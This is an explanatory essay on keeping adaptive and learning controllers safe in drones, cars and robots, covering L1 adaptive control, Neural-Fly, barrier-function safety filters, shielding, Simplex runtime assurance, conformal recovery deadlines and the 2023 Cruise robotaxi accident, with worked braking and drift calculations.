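L1 adaptive control, which dates from 2006, is a different answer to the problem Rohrs raised. In the drone example, one number, K, determines both how well the controller handles unknowns and how strongly it acts, so better performance brings the loop closer to instability. L1 control separates the two. *Safe Learning and Control with L1-Adaptation* (Hovakimyan, 2021) describes its three parts. A state predictor calculates how the machine should be moving. An adaptation law compares this with how it actually moves and keeps updating an estimate of whatever the model has missed. A low-pass filter then passes only the slower part of the resulting correction to the actuators, so the estimate can change very fast without shaking the machine.

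A simple filter with a cut-off of 2 radians per second would let through only a quarter of the drone's correction at the frequency where the delayed loop began to oscillate. But it would also hold back corrections that the drone needs. Even with a perfect estimate of the wind, about 10% of a gust that comes and goes every 31 seconds would remain uncorrected, and about 71% of one that comes and goes every three seconds. To choose the cut-off, the designers would still have to know roughly how long the delays are and how fast the wind changes, which is much the same knowledge they would need to choose a cap.

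Hovakimyan, who helped to develop the method, says that it guarantees bounds on performance and margins of robustness. The marine electronics company Raymarine uses it in autopilots, and researchers have tested it on an F-16 and on a Learjet that can imitate aircraft that handle poorly. On the Learjet, it restored safe and consistent handling after the researchers had altered the plane's dynamics. Those flights are good evidence that the method copes with the alterations they tried, but weaker evidence that it would cope with faults nobody anticipated.

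### Learning beforehand and adapting a few coefficients

A neural network can represent far more complicated effects than a single gain can, but it may have thousands of weights or more, and nobody knows how to write a sensible cap for each. Neural-Fly, a drone controller from the California Institute of Technology, gets around this by doing most of the learning on the ground. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, write the unexplained force on the drone as

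force ≈ φ(position, velocity) × a(wind)

where φ is a neural network that stays frozen in flight and a is a list of 12 coefficients that the controller adapts. The network supplies a set of typical patterns of aerodynamic force, and the coefficients say how much of each pattern is present in today's wind.

Training used 12 minutes of flight data, two in each of six steady winds, and took five minutes on a desktop computer. Because a drone leans into the wind, the network could have identified the wind from the drone's posture and memorised the six cases. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind from the first network's output, and penalised the first whenever the prediction was good. This pushed the information about the wind into the coefficients, which the controller could adjust.

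Three things change the coefficients in flight: the error in the predicted force, the tracking error, and a steady pull towards zero, like the leak in the drone example. The calculation takes about 10 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. O'Connell and colleagues argue that adapting the entire network on board would be too slow for the control loop and could destabilise it with unpredictable outputs. To let the entire network adapt safely, engineers would need to certify a whole region of network weights.

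They compared the controllers on a figure-of-eight course in a wind tunnel. The table gives the mean distance from the intended path in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with slow error correction | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI, which estimates the force directly | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
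| Neural-Fly's adaptation without the network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, network trained on another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

The training winds reached only 6.1 metres per second, so the columns for 8.5 and 12.1 test the drone under distribution shift. Neural-Fly's error tripled between still air and the strongest wind but was still the lowest in every column. Most of its advantage over the conventional controller came from adaptation itself. In the varying wind, adaptation without the network cut the error from 28.2 to 12.1 centimetres, and adding the network cut it further to 6.9. The version trained on a different, lighter drone did nearly as well, which suggests that the frozen part had captured something general about air and rotors.

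L1 control did well in light wind, but in the strongest wind it did hardly better than the conventional controller. O'Connell and colleagues attribute this to delay in estimating the force. Less filtering would shorten the delay but let in more noise. The team set up the competing controllers itself, so another team might have achieved better results with L1.

Neural-Fly comes with a stability theorem that takes disturbances into account, unlike the simple proof above. It says that the tracking error shrinks exponentially towards a limit made up of

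C₁ × (force the network cannot represent) + C₂ × (measurement noise) + C₃ × (λ × size of the coefficients + how fast they change)

where λ is the strength of the pull towards zero and the C's are constants that depend on the design. The term with λ is the price of preventing drift. The theorem tells engineers what would make the drone less accurate, such as a gustier wind or a poorer position sensor. Outdoors, relying on GPS in a breeze of up to 17 km/h, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres, about twice what the drone managed in a similar wind in the tunnel.

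The theorem doesn't cover two risks to people nearby. It describes the eventual error, but a gust can push a drone into someone before the error settles. It also assumes that the motors deliver whatever force the controller requests, and O'Connell and colleagues say that flight near the motors' limits needs more research. Saturated actuators contributed to the destruction of the X-15. The average errors in the table don't account for either risk. In one demonstration, the drone flew through a gate with about 10 centimetres to spare in a wind of 3.1 metres per second. At 12.1 metres per second, its average error alone would have used up most of that clearance.

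## Checking each action before it is carried out

A safety filter is a separate check between the controller (called a policy when it is learned) and the motors or brakes. It changes an action only if that action would take the machine out of its safe set, the states from which it can still avoid a defined harm. Because the argument for safety depends on the filter, the policy can be a neural network that nobody has verified and that changes every night.

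*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a filter: a monitor that calculates the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when to use those actions.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian who is standing in the road. It travels at speed v, its brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then slow it at a rate b. To stop in time it needs a gap of

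v t + v²/(2b)

At 10 m/s (36 km/h) with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the gap depends heavily on the surface:

| Braking rate b | Roughly what surface | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | Dry asphalt | 9.25 m |
| 3 m/s² | Packed snow | 19.7 m |
| 2 m/s² | Rough ice | 28 m |
| 1 m/s² | Smooth ice | 53 m |

If D is the actual distance to the pedestrian, the margin is

h = D − v t − v²/(2b)

and the safe set is every state in which h is at or above 0. To keep the car there, the filter allows only actions that satisfy

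dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. If some available action always satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, give the formal version. At the edge of the safe set the condition says that h may not fall at all. Further inside, h may fall, but more and more slowly as the edge gets closer.

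For the car, take α(h) = h, with time in seconds. The condition then sets a minimum braking rate u:

u ≥ (v − h)/(t + v/b)

With b = 8 and the car travelling at 10 m/s, the filter requires no braking until the pedestrian is 19.25 metres away. At that speed, it requires 3.2 m/s² at 14.25 metres and 6.5 m/s² at 9.25 metres. The last figure is below 8 because the formula still reserves 3 metres for the delay. The filter passes on the permitted action closest to the one proposed, so if the policy is already braking at 4 m/s² when the minimum is 3.2, the filter changes nothing. A steeper α makes the filter intervene later and require harder braking. With α(h) = 5h, it would require no braking until 11.25 metres.

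All this depends on measuring D correctly and knowing the shape of whatever the machine must avoid. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a filter on robot policies that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%, a large improvement but still far too high for a robot next to a person. The rate was also 27% on a separate benchmark with static hazards, so the hazards' movement probably doesn't explain all the collisions.

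### Reachability and shielding

The formula for h is simple because the car only brakes in a straight line. For a machine with more options, engineers can compute the safe set by reachability analysis. They treat the problem as a game between the controller and a disturbance such as wind, and calculate for every state x

V(x) = the smallest margin that ever occurs if the controller does its best and the disturbance its worst

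If the machine starts in a state where V is zero or greater, it can stay safe. The calculation also gives the best evasive action in each state, so a filter can let the policy act unchanged inside the safe set and substitute the evasive action at the edge.

The drawback is that this takes a lot of computation. On a grid with 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and eight need 10¹⁶. For a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, Bajcsy reports that recomputing the safe set from scratch took 51.7 seconds, starting from the previous answer took 12.5, and updating only the affected states took 0.9. A car at 10 m/s travels 9 metres in 0.9 seconds, almost the full distance it needs to stop on dry asphalt. The guarantees also depend on obstacles staying still and on the robot correctly perceiving everything in its field of view.

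One way around this is to compute the answers for many conditions beforehand. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to approximate V for a car described by eight variables, with the friction coefficient as an extra input. When the grip changes, the filter looks up the answer for the new friction coefficient. But the network only approximates V, and they treat it as uncertified.

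A closely related method, shielding, uses a monitor that overrides any action it can't show to be safe under a model of the environment. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that has to stop before the end of its permitted track. The train may accelerate only if it could still brake in time after one more control cycle at full acceleration. Engineers can use a theorem prover to prove that this rule keeps the train safe whatever policy controls it, provided the model is right.

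### When the car has learned the wrong braking rate

Now suppose the car has learned b = 8 on dry roads and turns onto ice, where the true value is 2. The pedestrian is 9.25 metres away, and the filter calculates that h is exactly zero, so the car is just inside its safe set. It covers 3 metres before the brakes respond. In the remaining 6.25 metres, its speed falls only to

√(100 − 2 × 2 × 6.25) = 8.7 m/s

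and it hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h. The gentler filter, which starts braking at 19.25 metres, fails too, because the car needs 28.

A car that always assumed ice would have to slow to about 20 km/h to be able to stop within 9.25 metres, even on a dry road, where 36 km/h would be safe. This is a good reason to let b adapt.

If b is too low, the car mostly loses time, but if b is too high, the car may not detect the error until it can no longer stop. At 15 metres from the pedestrian, h is 5.75 with b = 8, but it drops to −13 as soon as the car corrects b to 2. Correcting b immediately is still right because braking at once reduces the impact, but the car no longer has enough distance to stop. A filter may therefore tighten at once, even on a single bad reading, but should relax only on strong evidence.

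How strong? Suppose each braking test measures b with a standard error of 1 m/s², and the designers want noise alone to make the car's value too high only once in a million times. If n independent tests average 8, the car may use

8 − 4.75/√n

After four tests, the car's estimate of its braking deceleration is 5.6 m/s², which requires a gap of 11.9 metres. After 25 tests, the estimate is 7.05 m/s² and the gap shrinks to 10.1 metres. These results are evidence only about the surface tested, so when the car turns onto a shaded road or the temperature drops below freezing, it should return to a cautious estimate without waiting for a reading from the new surface.

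Simulations by Sahin and colleagues, in which a car had to stay on a track while driving close to its limits, broadly support this asymmetry. When the true friction coefficient was 0.72, the car left the track in 73% of trials if the filter assumed 0.92, and in 17% if it assumed 0.52. But when the true value was 0.92, the car left the track about equally often for errors of 0.2 in either direction (40% and 43%). Assuming less grip is the safe choice for a car braking in a straight line, but not always for one cornering hard, which can leave the track because the filter steers and brakes as if there were little grip.

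The filter worked with errors of about 0.1 in the assumed grip, so even the better real-time estimators in Ojala's simulated drive would leave it little or no margin. Sahin and colleagues also tried the filter on a full-size car, with a professional driver who was trying to leave the track. It changed the driver's commands 84% of the time and kept the car's centre of gravity inside the boundaries in every session. That is impressive, but every session was on dry pavement, and the assumed grip was never more than 0.12 from the true value.

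### Filters that adapt

Taylor and Ames let the filter's model change while the machine is moving. The model contains an unknown constant θ, and the filter keeps an estimate of it. They subtract a penalty for the error in that estimate from the margin:

H = h − (error in θ)²/(2γ)

where γ sets how fast the estimate adapts. As in the proof for the drone's gain, the right adaptation rule makes the unknown error cancel, and the filter can always choose an action that keeps H from falling. Since h is never smaller than H, the machine stays in its safe set if H starts at or above zero.

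For H to start there, the designers need a limit c on the initial error, and γ must be at least c²/(2h₀), where h₀ is the starting margin. If c is 1, γ must be at least 0.5 for a starting margin of 1 and at least 5 for a margin of 0.1. A machine that starts close to the edge therefore has to adapt quickly, which is dangerous if its sensors and motors respond slowly.

The filter also has to satisfy a stricter condition, dh/dt ≥ 0, so the machine can't use up any of its margin. Taylor and Ames show why with a one-variable example in which an adaptive filter that uses the ordinary condition eventually lets the machine leave its safe set. To make the stricter condition practical, they define h so that it stays constant until the machine gets near the edge of that set. Their cruise control simulation treats the coefficients of rolling resistance as unknown. Ice is a harder case because it changes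 the effect of braking, which the method assumes is known.

Later versions loosen some of these restrictions. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, prepare a family of barrier functions that covers every possible model, and the adaptation process selects among them. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) ties the safety margin to the accuracy of the estimate, and proves that the filter always permits at least the actions that a worst-case filter would. The evidence so far comes from simulations, including one of a drone flying through a narrow gate. Designers must also know the form of the equations in advance, so the method learns only some of the constants.

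*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) assumes less about the form of the disturbance. It combines reachability with a statistical model of the disturbance, meaning whatever force the equations leave out. At each state, the model gives a range that should contain the true disturbance with 95% probability, and the method computes the safe set from those ranges. Between updates, a quick check compares new measurements with the range. If the probability that the range is right falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even when the system is well inside the safe set.

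In tests of this method, small drones learned to fly up and down indoors. In one flight, the learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so the drone fell until the filter applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. Within about a minute the drone was roughly following its intended path, and it never crashed. In another flight, the drone recomputed its safe set after ten seconds of data, and the new set was too permissive. The quick check detected that the measurements were close to the edge of the range and kept the drone away from the floor until it had a better set, based on 20 seconds of data.

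In the clearest test, the researchers switched on a fan in mid-flight. The drone avoided the disturbed air when the check was running, but hit the floor repeatedly when it wasn't. This is good evidence for tightening a limit at once instead of waiting for the set to be recomputed, which took about two seconds in the earlier flight. However, the fan's effect grew gradually as the drone descended, which provided some warning that the edge of an ice patch would not. A range that is right 95% of the time at each state is also a weak basis for relaxing a limit near people.

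Feng and colleagues put more of the work into proofs that engineers complete before use. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If the brakes can command a deceleration B, the train can count on a braking rate of

(lowest possible θ) × B − (highest possible φ)

Engineers prove the shield safe for every value of these bounds, so the proof still holds when the bounds change. For a car with B = 8, bounds of 0.5 and 1 guarantee a braking rate of 3 m/s² and require a gap of 19.7 metres in the pedestrian example. If measurements narrow the bounds to 0.9 and 0.2, the guaranteed rate rises to 7 m/s² and the gap shrinks to 10.1 metres. The software may narrow a bound only through inference rules that the engineers have also proved sound, given a known level of noise. Each inference still has a small chance of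 being wrong, and the system limits the total of those chances.

This is a rigorous way to relax restrictions when the evidence is strong, but it has no equivalent for tightening them. The proof requires that new knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one, which is reasonable if θ and φ are constant but not if the road freezes. In another example, the slope of the track varies, and each measurement becomes less informative as the train moves away from where it was taken. For a car, that could mean assuming that grip falls by at most 0.01 per metre, so a reading of 0.8 would support a grip of only 0.6 twenty metres further on. But grip can drop from 0.8 to 0.1 within a metre, and allowing for this would make every reading nearly useless.

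### Limits on the long-run error rate

Adaptive conformal inference does without a model of the road or the noise. It only watches how often its own predictions fail and adjusts its caution to match. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to a filter whose safety score comes from a neural network. The policy keeps control only if its predicted score clears a threshold plus an extra margin. The filter chooses that margin from its past overestimates, so that a share r of them were larger. After each step, it updates r:

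new r = old r + s × (target − error)

where error is 1 if the last score fell short by more than the margin and 0 if it didn't, and s sets the speed of adaptation. With a target of 0.2 and s = 0.05, each error lowers r by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.01. The filter therefore tightens four times as fast as it relaxes.

The theorem behind the method guarantees that, with these settings and r starting at 0.2, the share of errors over T steps can exceed the target by at most 17/T, or 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 steps. This bound holds even if conditions change, which is the method's main attraction.

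In a simulated task where a car had to reach goals among obstacles, the adaptive filter greatly reduced the number of unsafe steps, but the car also reached far fewer goals. An average run of 1,000 steps included 287 unsafe steps without a filter, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive one, at a target of 0.1. A step counted as unsafe if the network gave it a bad score, which does not necessarily mean a collision. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one.

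Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft. It limits only the long-run error rate, so it gives a pedestrian little protection. Suppose a car makes ten checks a second with a target error rate of 1%. In an hour it makes 36,000 checks and may get 360 wrong. Someone who crosses in front of it for two seconds depends on 20 checks. If all 20 are wrong, the car has used less than 6% of the errors it is allowed for the hour and can still meet its target. Errors are likely to cluster in this way, because a filter trained mostly on empty roads will be least accurate when someone steps out.

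The update rule doesn't prevent this. After a few minutes without an error, r could have risen to 1. At s = 0.05, it would then take about 20 consecutive errors to bring r down to zero, where the safe policy has to take over. The margin would widen as r fell, but perhaps not fast enough.

Limits on total harm have a similar weakness. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) points out that a policy can stay within a cumulative limit and still take individual unsafe actions. His shield divides the remaining risk budget by the number of steps left and blocks any action whose risk exceeds the result. In four simulated driving tasks, it cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. But unused budget accumulates. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 per step and rises to 1 if the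 first 90 steps use none of the budget. The shield can tighten the limit in dense traffic, but otherwise it allows ten times as much risk per step when a pedestrian appears at the end of a quiet trip as it would at the start. To protect that pedestrian, the limit has to hold in the current situation, regardless of what happened earlier in the trip.

### A vehicle that kept learning under a filter

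A filter can also hinder learning. When it replaces an action, the result no longer depends on what the policy proposed, so the policy gets little information about how to improve. Frequent overrides slowed the falling drone's learning in this way. Cao and colleagues instead blend the policy's action with the safe one, giving the safe one more weight as the risk rises. This makes learning smoother, but a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the policy would pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback would pass it on the right, the average goes straight into it. Their design also allows for a hard check.

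Another solution is to penalise the policy whenever the filter has to correct it. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tried this in simulation, with cars that kept learning on a new map. Without a filter, they had between 1 and 2.3 collisions per kilometre while learning, depending on the reward. With filters that always kept a backup manoeuvre available, all 20 training runs were free of collisions. The policy itself also improved. When the researchers switched the filter off, it had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89.

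*Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with a real uncrewed ground vehicle. A human driver first recorded 24 trips around an obstacle, half on each side, and the policy learned to imitate them. The vehicle then continued learning in two new layouts, one where an obstacle blocked one of the two routes it had learned and one that required a figure of eight around two obstacles. Ten times a second, the policy proposed a point to drive towards. A filter predicted the path to that point and checked that the path met a barrier condition and that the vehicle could end in a state from which a backup controller could keep it safe. If the path failed either check, the filter looked for a different point.

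The researchers then tested the learned policies with the filter's corrections switched off, in 20 trials per layout. The vehicle had never trained in the third layout, a corner with two obstacles. The last column shows how often the filter corrected the policy in separate tests with corrections switched on, in the layout with the blocked route.

| | Blocked route | Figure of eight | New corner | Actions corrected |
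|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before online learning | 85% | 65% | 55% | 4.31% |
| After online learning | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0.68% |
| Fixed controller, no learning | 100% | 95% | 85% | n/a |

The vehicle made ten decisions a second, and the correction rate fell from about one every 2.3 seconds to one every 15 seconds. Li and colleagues report these rates but not the number of interventions, and they don't report how many collisions occurred in the vehicle's training runs. In the tests after online learning, the vehicle completed both training layouts without a collision and failed once in the new corner. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

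The fixed controller, which used the same kind of barrier check, hit an obstacle in the new corner. This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which holds only if the filter can always find a permitted path and the vehicle moves as predicted. Each prediction error uses up some of the margin. If the condition lets the margin shrink by at most 10% per step and the predictions are off by up to 2 centimetres per step, the vehicle can end up as much as 20 centimetres beyond the limit. Designers can add that distance to the margin only if they know how large the errors will be.

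The experiment is good evidence that a real vehicle can improve under a filter and come to need it less, but it does not show how the vehicle would perform around people, because all the obstacles stood still. In the figure of eight, the vehicle's closest approach to an obstacle averaged 80 centimetres. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers that distance in about half a second, during which the policy makes five decisions, so the filter would also have to predict where the person was going. No one tested whether a policy that has learned to pass fixed obstacles quickly and closely would leave more room for a child.

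## Handing control to a simpler system

Unlike a safety filter, which corrects individual actions, the Simplex architecture replaces the controller altogether when problems arise. An advanced controller, which may adapt, normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine's state, and a switching rule determines when to hand control to a fallback controller that engineers have verified separately. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about 20 years earlier and argues that it had become more important because advanced controllers were using unverified machine learning. Such schemes are known more broadly as runtime assurance.

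The fallback can be very simple. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the system that keeps some fighter jets from flying into the ground uses a fixed roll and pull-up. Engineers can analyse a fixed manoeuvre far more thoroughly than a neural network.

Where no such manoeuvre exists, the machine can check plans as it goes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that carries out a new command only if it has already checked a plan for staying safe afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. Neither controller has to be verified in advance. In one case study, this method prevented collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands.

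### When to switch

If a car is travelling at 36 km/h towards a pedestrian two metres away, no fallback can prevent a collision. The fallback therefore has to take over while the machine is still in a recoverable state, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines as one from which the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

How early is that? Take the car approaching a pedestrian again, with speed v, distance D and a fallback that brakes at a rate b. Let T be the longest time that can pass between one check by the monitor and the moment the brakes take hold. During that time the advanced controller may do the worst thing possible, which is to accelerate at its maximum rate A. The car then covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT before it starts to slow down. The monitor may leave the advanced controller in charge only if

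D > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

In an example with v = 10 m/s, b = 8 m/s² and A = 2 m/s², the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and needs 0.1 seconds to decide, and the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond. T is then 0.5 seconds and the limit is 12.8 metres. A monitor that allowed only for the brakes would set the limit at 9.25 metres, and in the worst case the car would hit the pedestrian at 27 km/h. Checking twice a second instead of ten times raises the limit to 18.5 metres.

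*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (Nigam and Talcott, 2023) addresses these two concerns with separate proofs, one that the monitor samples often enough and one that recovery finishes within a bounded time. Nigam and Talcott's software generates the proofs automatically. But any such proof needs a value for the braking rate, b. On rough ice, where b is 2, the limit is 35.5 metres. If the fallback takes its braking rate from the same adaptive estimate as the advanced controller, one wrong estimate can make both fail.

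The system also needs a rule for switching back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to the advanced controller once the system is safe and stable. Briefly entering the safe set isn't enough, because the system may leave it again. In a comparison in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), a simulated system started outside its safe set, with a margin of −1.35. A controller that made no allowance for errors in its model brought the system inside after 0.7 seconds, but the system then left and finished the five-second run at −5.32. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) covers a system with several operating modes, each run by either a learning controller or a fallback. It sets a minimum time in each mode and bounds the total time in fallback, so that the learning controller isn't switched off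 indefinitely.

### Controllers that must misbehave to recover

The distance formula leaves out a difficulty with adaptive controllers, which may have to move a system to learn how it responds. If a fault has reversed one of a drone's controls, so that a command to go left moves it right, the controller can discover this only by giving a command and detecting that the drone went the wrong way. The car that has to brake hard to measure grip has the same problem. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot may successfully hold a constant pose while learning almost nothing about its own dynamics.

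Say the drone is 20 centimetres to one side of its line and tries to return at a speed, in metres per second, equal to its distance in metres. With the control reversed, the error instead grows as

x = 0.2 × eᵗ

After one second the drone is 54 centimetres off. If the controller identifies the fault at that moment and reverses its commands, the drone is 20 centimetres off a second later. A monitor with a limit of 50 centimetres would trip after 0.92 seconds, less than a tenth of a second before the controller identifies the fault.

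Worse, the fallback controller may be unable to handle the fault. If the drone's controls are reversed, a simple controller that assumes they are normal would keep pushing it away from its line. Tests on a simulated spacecraft in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) suggest that this is a real concern. A learned controller that inferred faults during flight recovered from 97.8% of actuator reversals and 94.4% of changes in actuator strength. A conventional controller with no knowledge of the faults recovered from none. The best classical adaptive controller recovered from 55% of the changes in strength.

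Shojaei also found that a latching shield, which stays engaged once it has tripped, could suppress even a capable controller, so that the verified part of the system prevented the recovery it was supposed to protect.

### A deadline for recovery

Shojaei's solution is to give the controller a deadline. The shield accounts for the controller's adaptation, and takes over if the controller has not recovered by then. Split conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the deadline using a tolerated error rate, α, and the recovery times from a set of calibration faults.

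In the standard version of the method, engineers inject faults that they didn't use to train the controller, and record how long each successful recovery takes. With n recovery times in order, they set the deadline at the time in position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 recoveries and α = 5%, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. If the next recovery is of the same kind, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of taking longer than the deadline. This holds for any distribution of recovery times. A lower α requires more recoveries, at least 999 for α = 0.1%.

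The calibration has to leave out faults that the controller never recovers from. Shojaei's controller failed on 5.6% of the changes in strength. If engineers counted those failures as infinitely long recoveries, a deadline set so that at most 5% of recoveries exceed it would normally be infinite too, and the shield would never take over.

The 5% is therefore the rate at which the shield interrupts a controller that would have recovered. It does not limit the harm from a controller that never recovers, because that controller keeps control until the deadline. If the drone's deadline is two seconds and someone is a metre to the side of its path, a drone that never identifies the fault reaches that person after 1.6 seconds, before the shield takes over.

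So the deadline also needs a hard limit on how far the drone can stray, set by what the fallback can still do. If a fallback that doesn't rely on the faulty control needs 0.2 seconds to take over, it must start by the time the drone is 82 centimetres off its line, even if it can then stop the drone at once. The drone gets there after 1.4 seconds, before the two-second deadline, so the deadline makes no difference near this person. If the nearest person is five metres away, the hard limit moves out to 4.1 metres, which the drone would take three seconds to reach, so the controller gets its full two seconds. The method helps most where a system has room to go off course safely, as a spacecraft usually does and a delivery robot on a pavement usually doesn't.

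In Shojaei's tests, the deadline kept the controller 94.5% autonomous and still caught the failures to recover. The shield enforces nine formal rules, and a model checker, a program that searches for violations of a logical specification, confirmed that the shield's predictor is sound. The evidence for the shield is therefore stronger than the evidence for the deadline, which depends on the faults chosen for calibration.

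### Faults outside the calibration set

If the real fault is unlike the calibration faults, the 5% figure no longer applies. When recovery is merely slower than in calibration, the shield interrupts too many controllers that would have succeeded. A fault that makes the error grow faster is more dangerous. If the drone's reversed control is also twice as strong, the error grows as 0.2 × e²ᵗ, and the drone is nearly 11 metres from its line at the two-second deadline, instead of 1.5 metres.

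The hard limit would fail here too, because in the 0.2 seconds that the fallback needs, the drone's error would grow from 82 centimetres to 1.2 metres and the drone would hit the person. But to set the hard limit correctly, engineers need only a bound on how fast the error can grow, whereas to set the deadline they need calibration faults whose recovery times have a similar distribution to those of real faults.

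It is hard to judge how likely a fault outside the set is. Rushby argues in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that it is almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage to an aircraft. Even "part of one flight surface is missing" leaves open whether the piece came off cleanly or is still flapping. In Shojaei's results, the controller succeeded 57–67% of the time on faults outside the range used in training, and four times as much training data from inside the range lowered that rate. Engineers would have to train the controller on a wider variety of faults instead of collecting more of the same.

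A deadline that recalibrates itself during use would help only with slow changes, because recalibration requires new recovery times. The drone with the double-strength control would reach the person a metre away in 0.8 seconds, before it had supplied even one recovery time.

### Alternatives to a statistical deadline

Some recent methods try to keep the machine safe without making it identify the fault. Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) prove in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* that their controller meets both its safety limits and its control objective, with almost no unnecessary caution and no need for test movements. In one simulation in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, a system moving at nearly constant speed stayed safe without ever learning the true values of its unknown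 constants. Near people, this is preferable to letting a machine misbehave for a period. But designers must still know the form of the equations in advance, and damage such as a flapping piece of wing may not fit any form they wrote down.

The deadline can also be calculated from a model. *Reach-Stabilize Control* derives, without using calibration faults, a bound on recovery time that holds whenever its assumptions do. In the simulation described above, the bound was 2.3 seconds, while the adaptive controller that allowed for errors in its model recovered in 0.5 seconds. A monitor that used the bound as its deadline would never interrupt a recovery that met the assumptions, but it would give a failing controller more than four times as long as this recovery took.

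Engineers can also certify only the recovery mode. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) does this, and lets the main controller do anything as long as a certified switch to that mode remains possible. This seems the most promising approach for controllers that keep changing, because updating the main controller does not invalidate the certificate. The recoverable region must still match current conditions. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) builds that region while the machine is running, because how engineers characterise the region constrains any safe switching rule.

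Whether an adapted controller avoids violations depends heavily on how a violation is defined. In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) simulated a ship that met conditions outside its operational design domain. Their software recalculated the risk of each situation and blocked the worst ones, in practice by ordering a crash stop. The adapted controller avoided violations in 14 of 20 variants, while a fixed controller avoided them in none. But the requirement was only that the chance of a near-catastrophic encounter within the next 50 situations stay below 95%. The experiment shows that a controller can be recalculated to meet a stated limit, but this limit would be unacceptable for a ferry.

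### The Cruise accident

All these designs assume that the fallback brings the system to a safe state. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats safe stopping as a goal that a machine must actively pursue, which takes more than suppressing its current action. A drone that cuts its motors in flight can fall on people below. A car can stop almost anywhere, but on October 2, 2023, a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise injured a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to reach a better place to stop.

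A human-driven Nissan had hit the woman and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no one on board. Cruise (2024) later published a redacted investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed the sequence:

| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian lands 21.5 feet ahead; last moment at which braking could have prevented the impact |
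| −0.25 | The car commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | It detects that its wheels are turning unequally and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The car moved because its collision system had inferred a side impact. The system located the impact from tracking data recorded just before contact, when the lidar sensors it relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in that lane, but because its map mislabelled a lane edge, the software didn't register the car's position as a stopping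 place.

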